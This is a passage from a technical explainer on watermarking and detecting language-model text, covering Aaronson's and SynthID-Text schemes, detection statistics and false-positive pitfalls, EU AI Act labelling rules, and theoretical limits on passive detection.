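which is the probability that the model gave "overcast". The same argument works for any probabilities and any number of words. Li and colleagues proved that the rule is essentially unique. Under a mild consistency condition, no other way of scoring each token by its r and p and taking the highest gives the right probabilities.

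The tester has the text and the key but usually not the prompt, so the values of p are unknown. The values of r are enough. The tester calculates r for each token in the text and adds up

score = Σ ln(1 / (1 − r))

A token contributes a lot when its r is close to 1. Tokens in watermarked text tend to have high r values because a high r made them more likely to be chosen.

If the text is unrelated to the key, each r is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Lattimore (2026) notes in *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking* that each term in the sum then follows an exponential distribution with mean 1 and variance 1. A 100-token text by any person or unmarked model therefore scores 100 on average and has about a 1% chance of exceeding 125.

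A watermarked text scores higher when the model's word choices were less predictable. When k words are equally likely, the chosen word adds an average of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k to the score. This is 1.5 for two words and 2.9 for ten. When only one word is possible, it is 1, the same as in unmarked text. The choice between "overcast" and "grey" adds about 1.42 on average. If every choice in a 100-token text were like that one, the text would score 142 on average and exceed the threshold more than 90% of the time. Real text mixes predictable and unpredictable choices. Aaronson reports that a few hundred tokens gave a reasonable signal with an OpenAI prototype.

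Aaronson later described the scheme in *Theory and AI Alignment* as replacing some of a model's entropy with keyed numbers. It therefore can't work with a model that always picks the most probable token, because that model has no randomness to replace.

### SynthID-Text

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text uses the key in a different way. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, call its method tournament sampling. A small tournament with three rounds works as follows:

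1. A hash of the key and the last four tokens provides a random seed.
2. From the seed, three functions each give every token in the vocabulary a value of 0 or 1.
3. The software draws eight candidates from the model's own probabilities. The same token can appear more than once.
4. The candidates meet in pairs. In the first round, the candidate with the higher value under the first function wins, and the software settles ties at random.
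5. The four winners meet in a second round under the second function, and the last two in a third round under the third. The final winner becomes the next token.

A single round is enough to see why the probabilities survive. Suppose the software draws two candidates, each of which is "overcast" with a probability of 0.75 and "grey" with 0.25. The key's values for the two words have four equally likely combinations:

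| Value of "overcast" | Value of "grey" | When "overcast" wins | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | unless both candidates are "grey" | 0.9375 |
| 0 | 1 | only if both candidates are "overcast" | 0.5625 |
| 1 | 1 | as often as without a watermark | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0 | as often as without a watermark | 0.75 |

The average is 0.75, so "overcast" keeps its original probability. But the winning token has a value of 1 about 59% of the time instead of 50%, and this difference is the watermark's signal.

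The balance requires exactly two candidates in each match. With three, the average for "overcast" would fall to about 0.727. Dathathri and colleagues offer larger matches for users who will accept some loss of quality in exchange for stronger detection.

The test statistic is the average of all the values over every token and every round. In text unrelated to the key, each value is like the toss of a fair coin. The experiments mostly used 30 rounds, so a 200-token text provides 6,000 values, and their average has a standard deviation of 0.5/√6,000, or about 0.0065. An average above 0.515 would occur by chance in about 1% of such texts. Each round reduces the randomness left in the choice of token, so 30 rounds provide less than 30 times the evidence of one.

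A tournament of 30 rounds would start with more than a billion candidates, but the software can calculate the resulting probabilities without drawing them all. In one test, the watermark slowed text generation by only 0.57%. In texts of the same length, SynthID-Text detected more watermarked text than Aaronson's scheme, especially when the model's word choices were more predictable.

To test whether watermarking affected quality, Dathathri and colleagues ran a live experiment on Google's chatbot Gemini. They sent a random share of users' requests to a watermarked version and an equal number to the ordinary one, then compared the ratings on about 20 million responses. The rate of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01% and the rate of thumbs-down ratings by 0.02%. Both differences favoured the watermarked version, but neither was statistically significant.

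A sample of that size would probably have revealed any loss of quality that ordinary users noticed and cared about, but it could not reveal changes that users don't rate, such as less variety between answers to the same question. In a smaller study, raters compared marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side. Their ratings showed no significant difference in grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

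### What "distortion-free" means

Aaronson's rule and the two-candidate tournament are both distortion-free. Kuditipudi and colleagues define the term precisely. A sampling rule is distortion-free if, for every set of model probabilities p and every token w,

P(the rule chooses w) = p(w)

where the probability on the left is an average over random keys. For a complete text, the corresponding condition is that the share of keys that would lead the software to write a given text equals the probability of that text under the original model.

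With one fixed key, Aaronson's rule always makes the same choice after the same words. If 1,000 users sent the same prompt and reached the same point in the text, an unmarked model would write "overcast" about 750 times. The watermarked model would write it either 1,000 times or never, depending on the key. The share averages 75% only across many keys.

Anyone who can repeat a prompt could notice this without knowing the key. Repetition can also appear within a single response. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that schemes that hash recent tokens, including Kirchenbauer's and Aaronson's, produced visible repetition on prompts such as "Give me a list of 20 movies." When the same few words recur, the key produces the same numbers, which push the software towards the same continuation.

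SynthID-Text reduces the problem by recording the four-token contexts in each response. When one recurs, it draws the next token without the watermark. The guarantee then covers a whole response, although different responses to the same prompt are still less varied than they would be without a watermark. A longer record would extend the guarantee to several responses but weaken detection.

Kuditipudi and colleagues use a long list of random numbers as the key instead of hashing the text. Each response starts at a random place in the list. A single response follows the model's original distribution exactly, and so does a series of responses that never reuses part of the list. The tester has to search the whole list for the stretch that best fits the text, so a longer list makes detection slower and somewhat weaker.

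A text can have exactly the right distribution and still carry a signal. Li and colleagues' simplest example is a model with a vocabulary of just 0 and 1. Suppose the model gives each a probability of 50%. The software writes 0 if the key's next number is 0.5 or less, and 1 otherwise. To anyone without the key, 20 tokens look like 20 tosses of a fair coin, because they have the same distribution. A tester with the key finds that all 20 agree with the key's numbers, which would happen by chance in only about one text in a million.

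Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), which describes a version of SynthID-Text for Claude models, compares this to a game of Monopoly in which players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The moves are as good as random to the players, but someone who later sees the list of moves and knows pi can work out that they came from it.

A single distortion-free text can therefore pass every test of letters, words, punctuation, errors and predictability and still be detectable with the key. A passive test doesn't use the key, so it must flag marked and unmarked texts from the same model at the same rate. If the model wrote exactly as people do, no passive test could tell its texts from human ones, but the watermark test would still work.

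For the same reason, a distortion-free watermark doesn't hide a model's existing patterns. A model that overuses "crucial" or writes unusually predictable prose will continue to do so, and passive detectors will work no better or worse than they did without the watermark.

Some writers object to watermarks in prose, including the technology writer John Gruber, who criticised Anthropic's as an adulteration of the text. Aaronson, in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, replied that users cannot tell keyed choices from random ones. The definition supports Aaronson for a single response, since the software would otherwise have made those choices at random. The objection is stronger against green lists, which make some words more likely than they would be under the model's own probabilities.

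### Finding the best score

Aaronson's score was a reasonable choice, but many others would also work, and statisticians have studied which detects the most watermarked text. The likelihood ratio is again the best choice by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, but calculating it requires the model's probability for every token, which the tester can't recover without the prompt.

Li and colleagues get around this with a pivotal statistic, a quantity whose distribution under the null hypothesis is the same whatever the model's probabilities were. In Aaronson's scheme, this statistic is r, the number the key assigns to the token in the text. In any unmarked text, r is uniformly distributed, so the tester can apply any scoring function to it and still calculate the correct threshold, with the choice of function affecting only the test's power.

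In watermarked text, r is no longer uniform. Its density is the sum of r^(1/p − 1) over all the candidate tokens. For "overcast" and "grey" this is

r^(1/3) + r³

The density in unmarked text is 1, so this expression is also the likelihood ratio for one token. An r of 0.9 is 1.7 times as likely in watermarked text as in unmarked text, while an r of 0.2 is less likely in watermarked text by about the same factor. If every choice had probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, the sum of the logarithms of these ratios over the whole text would be the best possible score.

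In real text, the probabilities change at every token. Li and colleagues assume only that no token's probability exceeds some limit, and look for the score that performs best in the least favourable case. If the limit is 0.75, that case has two possible tokens, with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, so the best score is the logarithm of the expression above. Their formulas imply that, for long texts in this case, Aaronson's score would need about 44% more tokens to miss an equally small share of watermarked texts. Another proposed score, the sum of ln r, would need about 11% more.

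Aaronson's score does better than ln r only when the limit is above about 0.82. Li and colleagues examined about 5,000 tokens from GPT-3.5 and found that the most probable candidate's probability was above that level 57% of the time. This helps explain why Aaronson's score had usually done better in earlier experiments.

Much of the disagreement between scores is about values of r very close to 1. In the example with two words, no value of r can favour the watermark by more than 2 to 1. Aaronson's score has no upper limit, so a few tokens with high r by chance can raise an unmarked text's total, and the threshold has to allow for them. But if the remaining 25% is spread over hundreds of rare words, an r of about 0.999 becomes strong evidence of the watermark, because a word with a probability of 0.001 typically wins only when its r is about that high.

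Lattimore's score is designed to use this evidence. It replaces ln(1/(1 − r)) with 1/√(1 − r), which rises faster as r approaches 1, and caps it at a level that increases with the length of the text. Lattimore proves that this test is close to the best possible for whatever probabilities the model has, if those probabilities are drawn independently at each step. The guarantee improves most for predictable text. If one word has a probability of 1 − β and another has β, the number of tokens sufficient for detection grows roughly as 1/β, compared with roughly 1/β² in Aaronson's original guarantee.

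The test in *Predictive Likelihood Ratios for Language Model Watermark Detection* (Ma, 2026) calculates each token's likelihood ratio under many possible sets of probabilities, some with a few alternatives to the top word and some with many, and takes a weighted average, so it doesn't rely on any one set. It then multiplies the averages for all the tokens in the text.

Every assumed density adds up to 1 over the possible values of r, so in unmarked text the ratio for each token averages exactly 1. Ville's inequality then implies that the product of these ratios reaches 100 at any point in at most 1% of unmarked texts. The tester can therefore check after every token and stop as soon as the product reaches 100, without the correction that repeated checks normally require. A wrong assumption about the model's probabilities reduces the test's power but doesn't add false positives.

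Ma's experiments suggest that averaging makes the test more dependable, though not always more powerful. In simulations, the averaged test missed at most 0.8 percentage points more watermarked texts than the best rule tested. A version that assumed the remaining probability was spread evenly over the vocabulary missed up to 9.6 points more than the best rule. On real text from two open models, the averaged test beat that version in all eight comparisons that left room for improvement, but the best existing score generally separated marked from unmarked text better than the averaged test did.

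## Where watermark tests lose power or mislead

Even the best score can only add up the evidence in a text, and a short or predictable text may hold very little. For the green-list test, one formula gives the length a tester needs. If a share h of the text's T tokens is green, the number of green tokens is G = hT, and the test statistic becomes

z = (h − g)·√T / √(g(1 − g))

where g is the green share that chance would produce. Solving for T gives

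T = z²·g(1 − g) / (h − g)²

With g = 0.25 and a threshold of z = 4, the numerator is 16 × 0.1875, or 3. A text with a green share of 50% therefore needs 3/0.25², or 48 tokens. A text with a green share of 30% needs 3/0.05², or 1,200 tokens, which is 25 times as many because its surplus over g is a fifth as large.

At these lengths, the test would catch only about half of marked texts. To catch 95%, the tester would need about 104 tokens in the first case and 2,470 in the second.

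OpenAI's watermark, textGrain, is harder to detect in shorter passages. According to OpenAI figures that Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and about 95% of 400-token ones, at a target false positive rate of 1%. A stricter threshold would greatly reduce detection. If scores are normally distributed with the same spread in marked and unmarked text, a detector that catches 95% of watermarked passages at a 1% false positive rate would catch a little under 40% at a rate of 1 in 100,000.

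### Predictable text and mixed text

Predictable text gives a watermark few choices to act on. Anthropic explains that code generally carries less of the mark because it often has to be exact, although comments leave more freedom.

*TextSeal2* (2026), a paper on another distortion-free scheme, proves that for any such watermark, the average evidence per token, measured as the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, can't exceed the entropy that the key removes. To favour the watermark by 100,000 to 1, a text needs total evidence of ln 100,000, or 11.5. A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 0.69, so a text needs at least 17 such choices on average. If one token has a probability of 99% and the other 1%, the entropy is 0.056, and the text needs at least 206 choices.

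OpenAI's detection rates were "substantially lower" for mathematics, according to Rijo. Strengthening the watermark to compensate causes mistakes when it pushes the model away from the only right token. In *VOW*, Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a green-list watermark on a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The model's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 81.1% to 78.0%, and the share of programming tasks it solved fell from 54.9% to 50.0%.

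A test's power also depends on the design of the watermarking scheme. textGrain deliberately leaves some of each token choice to ordinary chance, so that the same prompt can still produce different answers. In *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026) study text in which the most likely token has all but a small share Δ of the probability. The length needed to detect the basic form of textGrain grows roughly as 1/Δ², compared with 1/Δ for Aaronson's scheme with the best available test. If Δ is 1%, that means about 10,000 tokens rather than 100, ignoring constant factors. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee trace the loss to the way textGrain divides up the vocabulary and the key's numbers, and they construct an example that keeps as much randomness but is easier to detect.

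Human writing dilutes the signal just as forced choices do. Suppose a share f of the tokens comes from a marked model with a green share of 50%, and a person wrote the rest. The green share of the whole text is then 0.25 + 0.25f, so the test needs 48/f² tokens. If the model wrote a fifth of the text, the green share is 30% and the test needs 1,200 tokens.

A marked passage can go undetected inside a longer document. A passage of 48 tokens with 24 green ones has a z of 4 when tested alone. In the middle of 1,152 tokens of human writing, it raises the green share of the whole document to only 26%, and z averages 0.8. Testing each passage separately would find it, but that requires many more tests.

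### When the p-value is wrong

Tests miss watermarks in short or predictable text. Wrong p-values are worse for writers, because the test may then flag unmarked text far more often than its stated false positive rate.

Repetition is one cause of false positives. The key always gives the same colour to the same sequence of tokens, so a repeated phrase adds no new evidence. Suppose a person writes a 200-token text in which 100 token pairs occur once and ten occur ten times each, perhaps because it repeats a disclaimer. A tester who treats all 200 as independent expects 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 6.1, and flags the text at 75. But each repeated pair adds either ten green tokens or none, so the true standard deviation is 14.4. About 5% of such texts would reach 75, while the tester expects about 3 in 100,000.

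*How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (Fernandez, Sander and colleagues, 2025) recommends the remedy of counting each sequence once, but warns that this may not be enough because some word sequences are more common than others in natural language. "Of the" occurs in most long English texts. If a company's key makes "the" green after "of", all those texts gain a green token, whoever wrote them.

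One such token is harmless, but many can add up. Suppose that each text has 200 different pairs, and that 30 common pairs occur in nearly every text. On average, a key makes 7.5 of those 30 green, but about one key in 20 makes at least 12 green. With 12, the common pairs give each text 4.5 more green tokens than average, and the false positive rate at a threshold of z = 4 rises to about 1 in 5,000, roughly six times the intended rate. The p-value is correct on average over all possible keys, but it can be wrong for the particular keys a company uses.

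Fernandez and colleagues dealt with this by trying 50 keys on unmarked text and keeping the one whose p-values were closest to the even spread that theory predicts. They then checked the false positive rates on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents. A watermark test therefore needs some ordinary writing to check the key, but the tester doesn't have to learn from it how people write.

Luan and colleagues ran a similar check on a million unmarked web texts. Their own detector, VOW, counts each sequence of three tokens once and calculates an exact binomial p-value. They compared it with LeftHash and SelfHash, two versions of the green-list scheme by Kirchenbauer and colleagues:

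| Promised false positive rate | False positives expected | VOW | LeftHash | SelfHash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 8,113 | 10,939 | 7,700 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 747 | 1,218 | 1,514 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 75 | 139 | 409 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 6 | 10 | 136 |

VOW flagged fewer texts than expected at every level. SelfHash did too at 1%, but at the strictest level it flagged almost 14 times as many as expected. A company that checked its detector only at 1% would miss this problem. Anyone who quotes a p-value of 1 in 100,000 needs to support it with a check on about a million texts.

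A watermark test's p-values can also be conservative, meaning that the true false positive rate is no higher than the stated one. *Keyrings and TextOrca*, which the French AI company Mistral published on 2 December 2026, describes such a test. It detected 91–95% of marked texts at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

### Many keys and many passages

Companies use different keys, so an examiner who doesn't know which model a student might have used may try several. Testing 20 passages of an essay against five keys takes 100 tests. If each test has a false positive rate of 1% and the errors are independent, an unwatermarked essay has a 63% chance of at least one positive result.

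The Bonferroni correction would limit the false-positive rate of each test to 1 in 10,000, which raises the threshold from z = 2.33 to z = 3.72. The required length grows with the square of z, so each passage would have to be about 2.6 times as long. Many documents are long enough for this, whereas the same correction removed most of the power of the thousand-word vocabulary test. If the examiner already uses a threshold of z = 4, the chance of at least one false positive across the 100 tests is only about 0.3%, provided the p-values are right.

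The correction for multiple testing has to count every key and passage tried, not just those that gave a result. Fernandez and colleagues could choose among 50 keys without invalidating their p-values because they chose before marking any text. If an examiner tries 50 keys on a suspicious essay and reports only the best match, the p-value is not valid.

### What EU law requires

Companies now mark text on a large scale mainly because of Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text must make their output machine-readable and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated. As Adobe Experience League explains, the duty depends on what is technically feasible for each medium, and the Act doesn't prescribe an algorithm. A provider could use methods such as watermarks, metadata or logs. Article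 50(2) exempts systems to the extent that they only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's input.

The European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice for meeting these duties on 10 June 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). It has one part for providers and another for organisations that use AI tools. The second part covers visible labels on deepfakes and on AI-generated text about matters of public interest. CEPA, a policy institute, notes that the labelling rules exempt content that has gone through genuine human review or editorial control. A publisher may therefore not have to label an article that still carries an invisible mark.

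About 190 organisations, including Anthropic, had signed the Code by August. Information Age also lists OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and reports that the rules exempt "very short text". This exemption makes statistical sense because a sentence or two provides little evidence, whatever threshold a test uses.

The law is less specific about who may run the test. Anthropic's help page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, describes detection for eligible organisations as a requirement of EU law. It lists regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups, but not members of the public. Luan and colleagues note that California requires large providers to offer everyone a free detection tool, but only for images, video and audio.

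### Who marks text and who can test it

Google started earliest. It has used SynthID-Text in Gemini since 2024, as Every's *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) recounts. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that it would use a version of the same method, and OpenAI followed in October with *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. The table gives the position as of December 2026:

| Company | Text that carries a mark | Who can run the detector |
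|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini's text | Users of a portal that Google operates |
| Anthropic | Output of 19 Claude models, worldwide | Eligible organisations and some business customers, in a private preview |
| OpenAI | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU, and the output of API customers who switch marking on | Researchers and expert organisations that OpenAI approves |

Anthropic's list runs from Claude Opus 3 to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and includes models that predate the law. For six older models, such as Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, the mark may be unreliable if a customer changes the token-sampling settings. Anthropic marks text everywhere because it has no lasting way to limit the mark to Europe.

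OpenAI chose a narrower start, announcing on 5 October that marking would reach eligible EU users on all plans over the following weeks. It has not made marking a global default, but API customers, who build OpenAI's models into their own products, can switch it on anywhere for selected models. They can do this for one project or a whole organisation, according to OpenAI's customer guide, *EU AI Act*. Rijo notes that OpenAI's documents don't name the models or explain which ChatGPT text is eligible, so an outsider can't tell whether a given answer should carry a mark.

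Information about error rates is patchy. OpenAI plans to release its technology as open source and has published detection rates for several subjects at a target false positive rate of 1%. The actual rate may differ from the target, and Brookings considers even 1% unlikely to be good enough for education. Anthropic's help page gives no error rates, and Every notes that Anthropic has not published its exact production settings. A school that received a positive result for Claude therefore could not work out how often the detector wrongly flags essays without the watermark.

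### Written, translated or proofread

A positive result is evidence that a marked model chose many of the words. Whether the model is the author in any ordinary sense depends on what the user asked it to do. Take three texts of 1,000 tokens that a model with a green-list watermark (g = 0.25) has returned to a user. The green shares are invented, with a lower one for the translation because the original restricts the choice of words:

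| What the model did | Green share | Average z |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the text from a short request | 50% | 18 |
| Translated a text that a person wrote | 40% | 11 |
| Proofread a person's text and changed 30 tokens | 25.75% | 0.5 |

In the first case, a positive result supports the conclusion that a machine wrote the text, though the facts and argument could still have come from the user's notes.

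The translation tests positive just as clearly. Anthropic confirms that its translations carry the watermark, because Claude chooses every word. The detector is correct, but a teacher who concluded that the student had not written the essay would be wrong. The teacher would need to see the version in the student's own language to tell a translated essay from a generated one. If the school forbids any use of AI, including translation, the positive result is relevant even without that version.

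The proofread text would nearly always test negative, even though a model returned every word. The model had no real choice of word when it was copying, so only the 30 corrections carry any signal. For z to average 4, the model would have to replace about 220 of the 1,000 tokens. At a looser threshold with a 1% false positive rate, about 130 would be enough. A text in which a person chose 78% of the words could therefore test positive, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff warns in *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*.

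Anthropic acknowledges that its watermark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. OpenAI says its detector can't determine how much a person contributed, who owns the text or whether it is accurate, as Sharma (2026) reports in *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark*. Neither company's watermark identifies the user, so a positive result on a student's essay doesn't show that the student used the model.

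A positive result can also occasionally be wrong about the model's involvement, through an ordinary false positive or deliberate forgery. Luan and colleagues show that someone who gets detailed feedback from a green-list detector can assemble text that tests positive without using the key or the marked model. In principle, someone could plant such text to discredit a writer.

### What a negative result means

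A negative result on a long, open-ended text is fairly good evidence that the text is not the unedited output of one particular watermarked model. In OpenAI's figures for psychology, the detector returns a negative result for 5% of marked 400-token passages and about 99% of unmarked ones, so a negative result is about 20 times as likely for an unmarked passage. At 200 tokens, it is about 5 times as likely.

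Most people who test a text want to know whether any AI wrote it, and a negative result is much weaker evidence on that question. Suppose only half the AI-written passages an examiner sees are intact, marked text from OpenAI. The rest might come from another company's model, from ChatGPT outside the EU, or from a downloadable model run without a watermark. At 200 tokens, the detector would find nothing in about 60% of all AI-written passages and in 99% of human ones, so the likelihood ratio in favour of a human author would be only 1.7 to 1.

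Thorough rewriting removes a watermark, but people can also weaken one without meaning to hide anything. *EntroBench* (2026), a benchmark that simulates the ordinary things users do with a model's answers, found that such behaviour can substantially degrade the signal. A negative result therefore can't rule out that a writer used AI, and the absence of watermarks in a collection of texts is poor evidence that people wrote them.

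### The arguments over deployment

The best argument for watermarking text is that it makes false accusations less likely, because a writer's style has no connection with the secret key. If the key is well checked, the provider can also set a far lower false positive rate than most passive tests allow. ArentFox Schiff suggests that a watermark could help a business verify a supplier's work or help a creator explain how they made a piece.

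A detector that is too unreliable for a disciplinary hearing could still be useful for filtering a large collection, where a missed or wrongly discarded page matters little. Fernandez and colleagues trace the first watermarks for machine-generated text to a 2011 method that Google Translate presumably used for such filtering, to keep its own translations out of future training data.

Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, points out that most people have no way to check text for Claude's watermark. ArentFox Schiff adds that only the company with the key can run its own test, so nobody can independently confirm the result. An accused student would have to trust the provider's software, its threshold and its count of how many tests it ran. OpenAI defends restricting access by citing the risk of false positives and missed watermarks. That risk is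 a fair reason to keep the tool from careless users, but it also makes an independent check more important for anyone facing an accusation.

Even accurate detection raises an objection about fairness. BetaNews' *OpenAI is developing a tool* reports that OpenAI, while still developing a text watermark, worried that marking could stigmatise non-native English speakers' use of AI as a writing aid. A learner who drafts in Chinese and has a model translate the draft will correctly test positive, while a native speaker with the same ideas doesn't need a translator. If examiners treat text that a model has processed as text it authored, much of the burden will fall on non-native speakers.

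Better detectors could address some of these complaints. With VOW, a user sends the provider disguised versions of the token sequences, so the provider never sees the text. The provider returns the keyed values with a cryptographic proof that it used the key it had committed to in advance. The user then calculates the result, and anyone with the text and the record can check it later. In tests, VOW found 99.4% of marked 200-token texts with its false positive rate set at 1 in 100,000, although its green list made the writing measurably less natural. VOW also tells users the colour of every sequence they ask about. Such feedback makes forgery possible, so a provider would probably have to limit each user's queries.

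## Will better models make detection impossible?

A tester who has text without a watermark must rely on passive tests, and some researchers expect these to stop working as models improve. The argument has three premises:

1. Developers train language models to match human text.
2. The better a model matches human text, the smaller the distance between the distribution of its texts and that of human texts.
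3. A small distance limits the accuracy of every passive test, including tests that nobody has invented yet.

If all three premises hold, passive detection must eventually fail. The third is a theorem, so most of the dispute is about how companies train their models and how much text a tester has.

### Total variation distance

The distance in question is the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions assign to any event. It runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no overlap. For human probabilities P and model probabilities Q, it is

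D = ½ · Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

where the sum runs over every possible text x. Suppose that a "text" is a single word describing a dog, and that there are only three choices:

| Word | People | Model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| big | 50% | 60% | +10 points |
| large | 30% | 35% | +5 points |
| huge | 20% | 5% | −15 points |

The absolute differences add up to 30 points, so D is 0.15. The event that best separates the two sources is "any word except huge", which has a probability of 95% for the model and 80% for people.

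Every test flags some set of texts as machine-written. Its power is the probability that the model produces a text in that set, and its false positive rate is the probability that a human does. The power can therefore exceed the false positive rate by at most D, the total variation distance between the distributions of model and human text.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this into a limit on the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots power against the false positive rate, and it can't rise above the false positive rate plus D. That cuts a triangle of area (1 − D)²/2 off the top of the unit square, which leaves

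AUC ≤ ½ + D − D²/2

| Distance D | Highest possible AUC | Highest possible power at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

At a distance of 0.5, the AUC could still be fairly high, but a test strict enough to support accusations would miss about half of all machine texts. Catching 90% of them at a false positive rate of 1% requires a distance of at least 0.89.

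The formula gives an upper bound on AUC that even the best test may not reach. In the three-word example, the bound is 0.64, but the best possible AUC is 0.58.

The theorem doesn't specify how large D is for real models, and D can't be calculated directly because there are far too many possible texts. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that D is smaller for more advanced models, and they tested this in two simplified settings. In the first, they trained small networks on artificial three-token sequences, and larger networks came closer to the true distribution. In the second, they compared four sizes of GPT-2 with WebText, the collection of web pages on which OpenAI had trained it. They sorted all tokens into five groups, replaced each token with its group and compared the resulting sequences. The distance was smaller for larger models.

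Sorting tokens into five groups hides most of the differences between texts, so the true distances could be much larger. GPT-2 was also a base model, so the experiment supports the second premise only for models trained solely to match a collection of human writing.

### Chat models learn to please users

The first premise describes base models well, but most people use chat models, which companies train further. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answers people will prefer. Further training then adjusts the chat model to maximise

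predicted preference − β · (divergence from the model before this step)

as Xu and Zubiaga (2025) explain in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability*. The second term keeps the model close to its starting point, and β sets how strongly. Neither term rewards the model for reproducing the range of human writing, so a model can become more popular with users while moving further from typical human prose.

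Lee, Tack and Shin (2024) found in *ReMoDetect* that models do overshoot human writing on reward-model scores. An ordinary reward model scored GPT-4's stories higher than human ones, and those scores alone separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.928, compared with 0.855 for average log-probability and 0.961 for Fast-DetectGPT. With extra training for detection, the reward model reached 0.988.

Direct comparisons of base and chat models also suggest that chat training makes a model's text easier to detect. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* that when Llama-3-8B continued human sentences, GPTZero and Pangram gave the base version's text average human probabilities of 97% and 99%, and the chat version's text 30% and 17%. Xu and Zubiaga compared the older Llama-7B before and after preference training and found that its answers became longer, more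 repetitive, less varied in syntax and meaning, and easier for detectors to recognise. Some of the difference in detection must come from length alone, since longer texts give a detector more evidence.

Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the base version of Qwen2.5-7B from its chat version with 96.8% accuracy. In their main experiments, the base models continued web pages while the chat models answered requests. If this comparison used the same setup, the texts would have differed even if both versions wrote in the same style.

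Matching the average writer is also not enough to make D small. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* cites an earlier study of base models in which human news writers differed more from one another than from any model. Such a model sits in the middle of the human range. Each of its texts may look ordinary, but a test can detect that they are too similar as a group, because the model rarely produces the unusual texts that some people write.

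A model can become more helpful without writing more like a human. This is a strong objection to the claim that detection must fail, but it depends on what companies reward in training. A company that tuned its model towards ordinary human prose could make it true again that better models write more like humans.

### Longer texts carry more evidence

The distance D also depends on how much text the tester has. Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2020), in *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models*, had already linked detectability to both length and model quality. If the tokens are independent and the false positive rate is fixed, the share of machine texts that the best test misses falls roughly as

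miss rate ≈ e^(−nK)

Here n is the number of tokens and K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from human language, in nats (units of natural logarithm) per token. K is also the natural logarithm of the ratio of the model's perplexity on human text to the lowest perplexity any model could reach. If the lowest possible perplexity were 10 and a model reached 10.1, K would be ln 1.01, or about 0.01.

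With 500 independent tokens, the miss rate for that model would be about e^(−5), or 0.7%. If a better model halved K, the tester would need 1,000 tokens for the same miss rate. On this account, better models make detection harder by requiring longer texts, and detection becomes impossible only if K reaches zero.

The formula is a large-sample approximation that leaves out the chosen false positive rate, and that rate matters a lot at 500 tokens. If the total evidence is roughly normally distributed, the best test with 1% false positives would miss about 20% of machine texts at that length. Lowering the miss rate to 0.7% would take about 1,150 tokens.

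In the same example, a divergence of 0.01 nats per token means that the distance D is at most 0.07 for a single token, but D grows to about 0.89 for 500 independent tokens. At a 1% false positive rate, that distance limits the power of any test to 90%, and the best test in this example has a power of about 80%.

In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) answer the impossibility argument by showing that the distance between collections of n independent samples approaches 1 exponentially as n grows. By their formula, the number of samples needed is proportional to 1/D², where D is the distance for one sample. Halving D therefore quadruples the number of samples needed, but enough samples will separate any two different distributions.

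Their experiments support the general trend better than the exact figures. They compared human news and Wikipedia passages with GPT-2's versions and calculated that the AUC of the best possible detector rises from 58% with single words to 97% with six-word sequences. But most six-word sequences occur only once in a collection of a few hundred passages, so two sets of human passages would also appear to overlap little. In another test, judging two texts from the same source together raised a simple classifier's AUC from 73% to 97%. If the scores were normally distributed, doubling the evidence would raise it only to about 81%, so the second text probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

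### When more text doesn't help

The sentences in a real text are not independent samples. Suppose a model always writes formally, half of all people do, and they differ in no other way. The model is then twice as likely as a person to produce a formal text. Once the tester has seen that the text is formal, further formal sentences add no evidence, so D stays at 0.5 however long the text is.

Most cases are less extreme. If 500 tokens carried only as much evidence as 100 independent ones, the approximate miss rate would be e^(−1), or 37%, instead of 0.7%. Varshney and colleagues acknowledge that assuming independence makes the test easier than it is with real text. Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a version of their result for dependent sentences. In that version, the number of sentences required rises with the number on each topic and with how strongly those sentences depend on one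 another.

*Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) points out that the impossibility result ignores both the length of a text and the number of texts available. But a tester may be unable to get more text. Someone investigating a suspected bot can collect hundreds of posts, while a teacher often has only one essay. Even hundreds of posts are not independent samples of human writing if one person wrote them all, because they share that person's habits.

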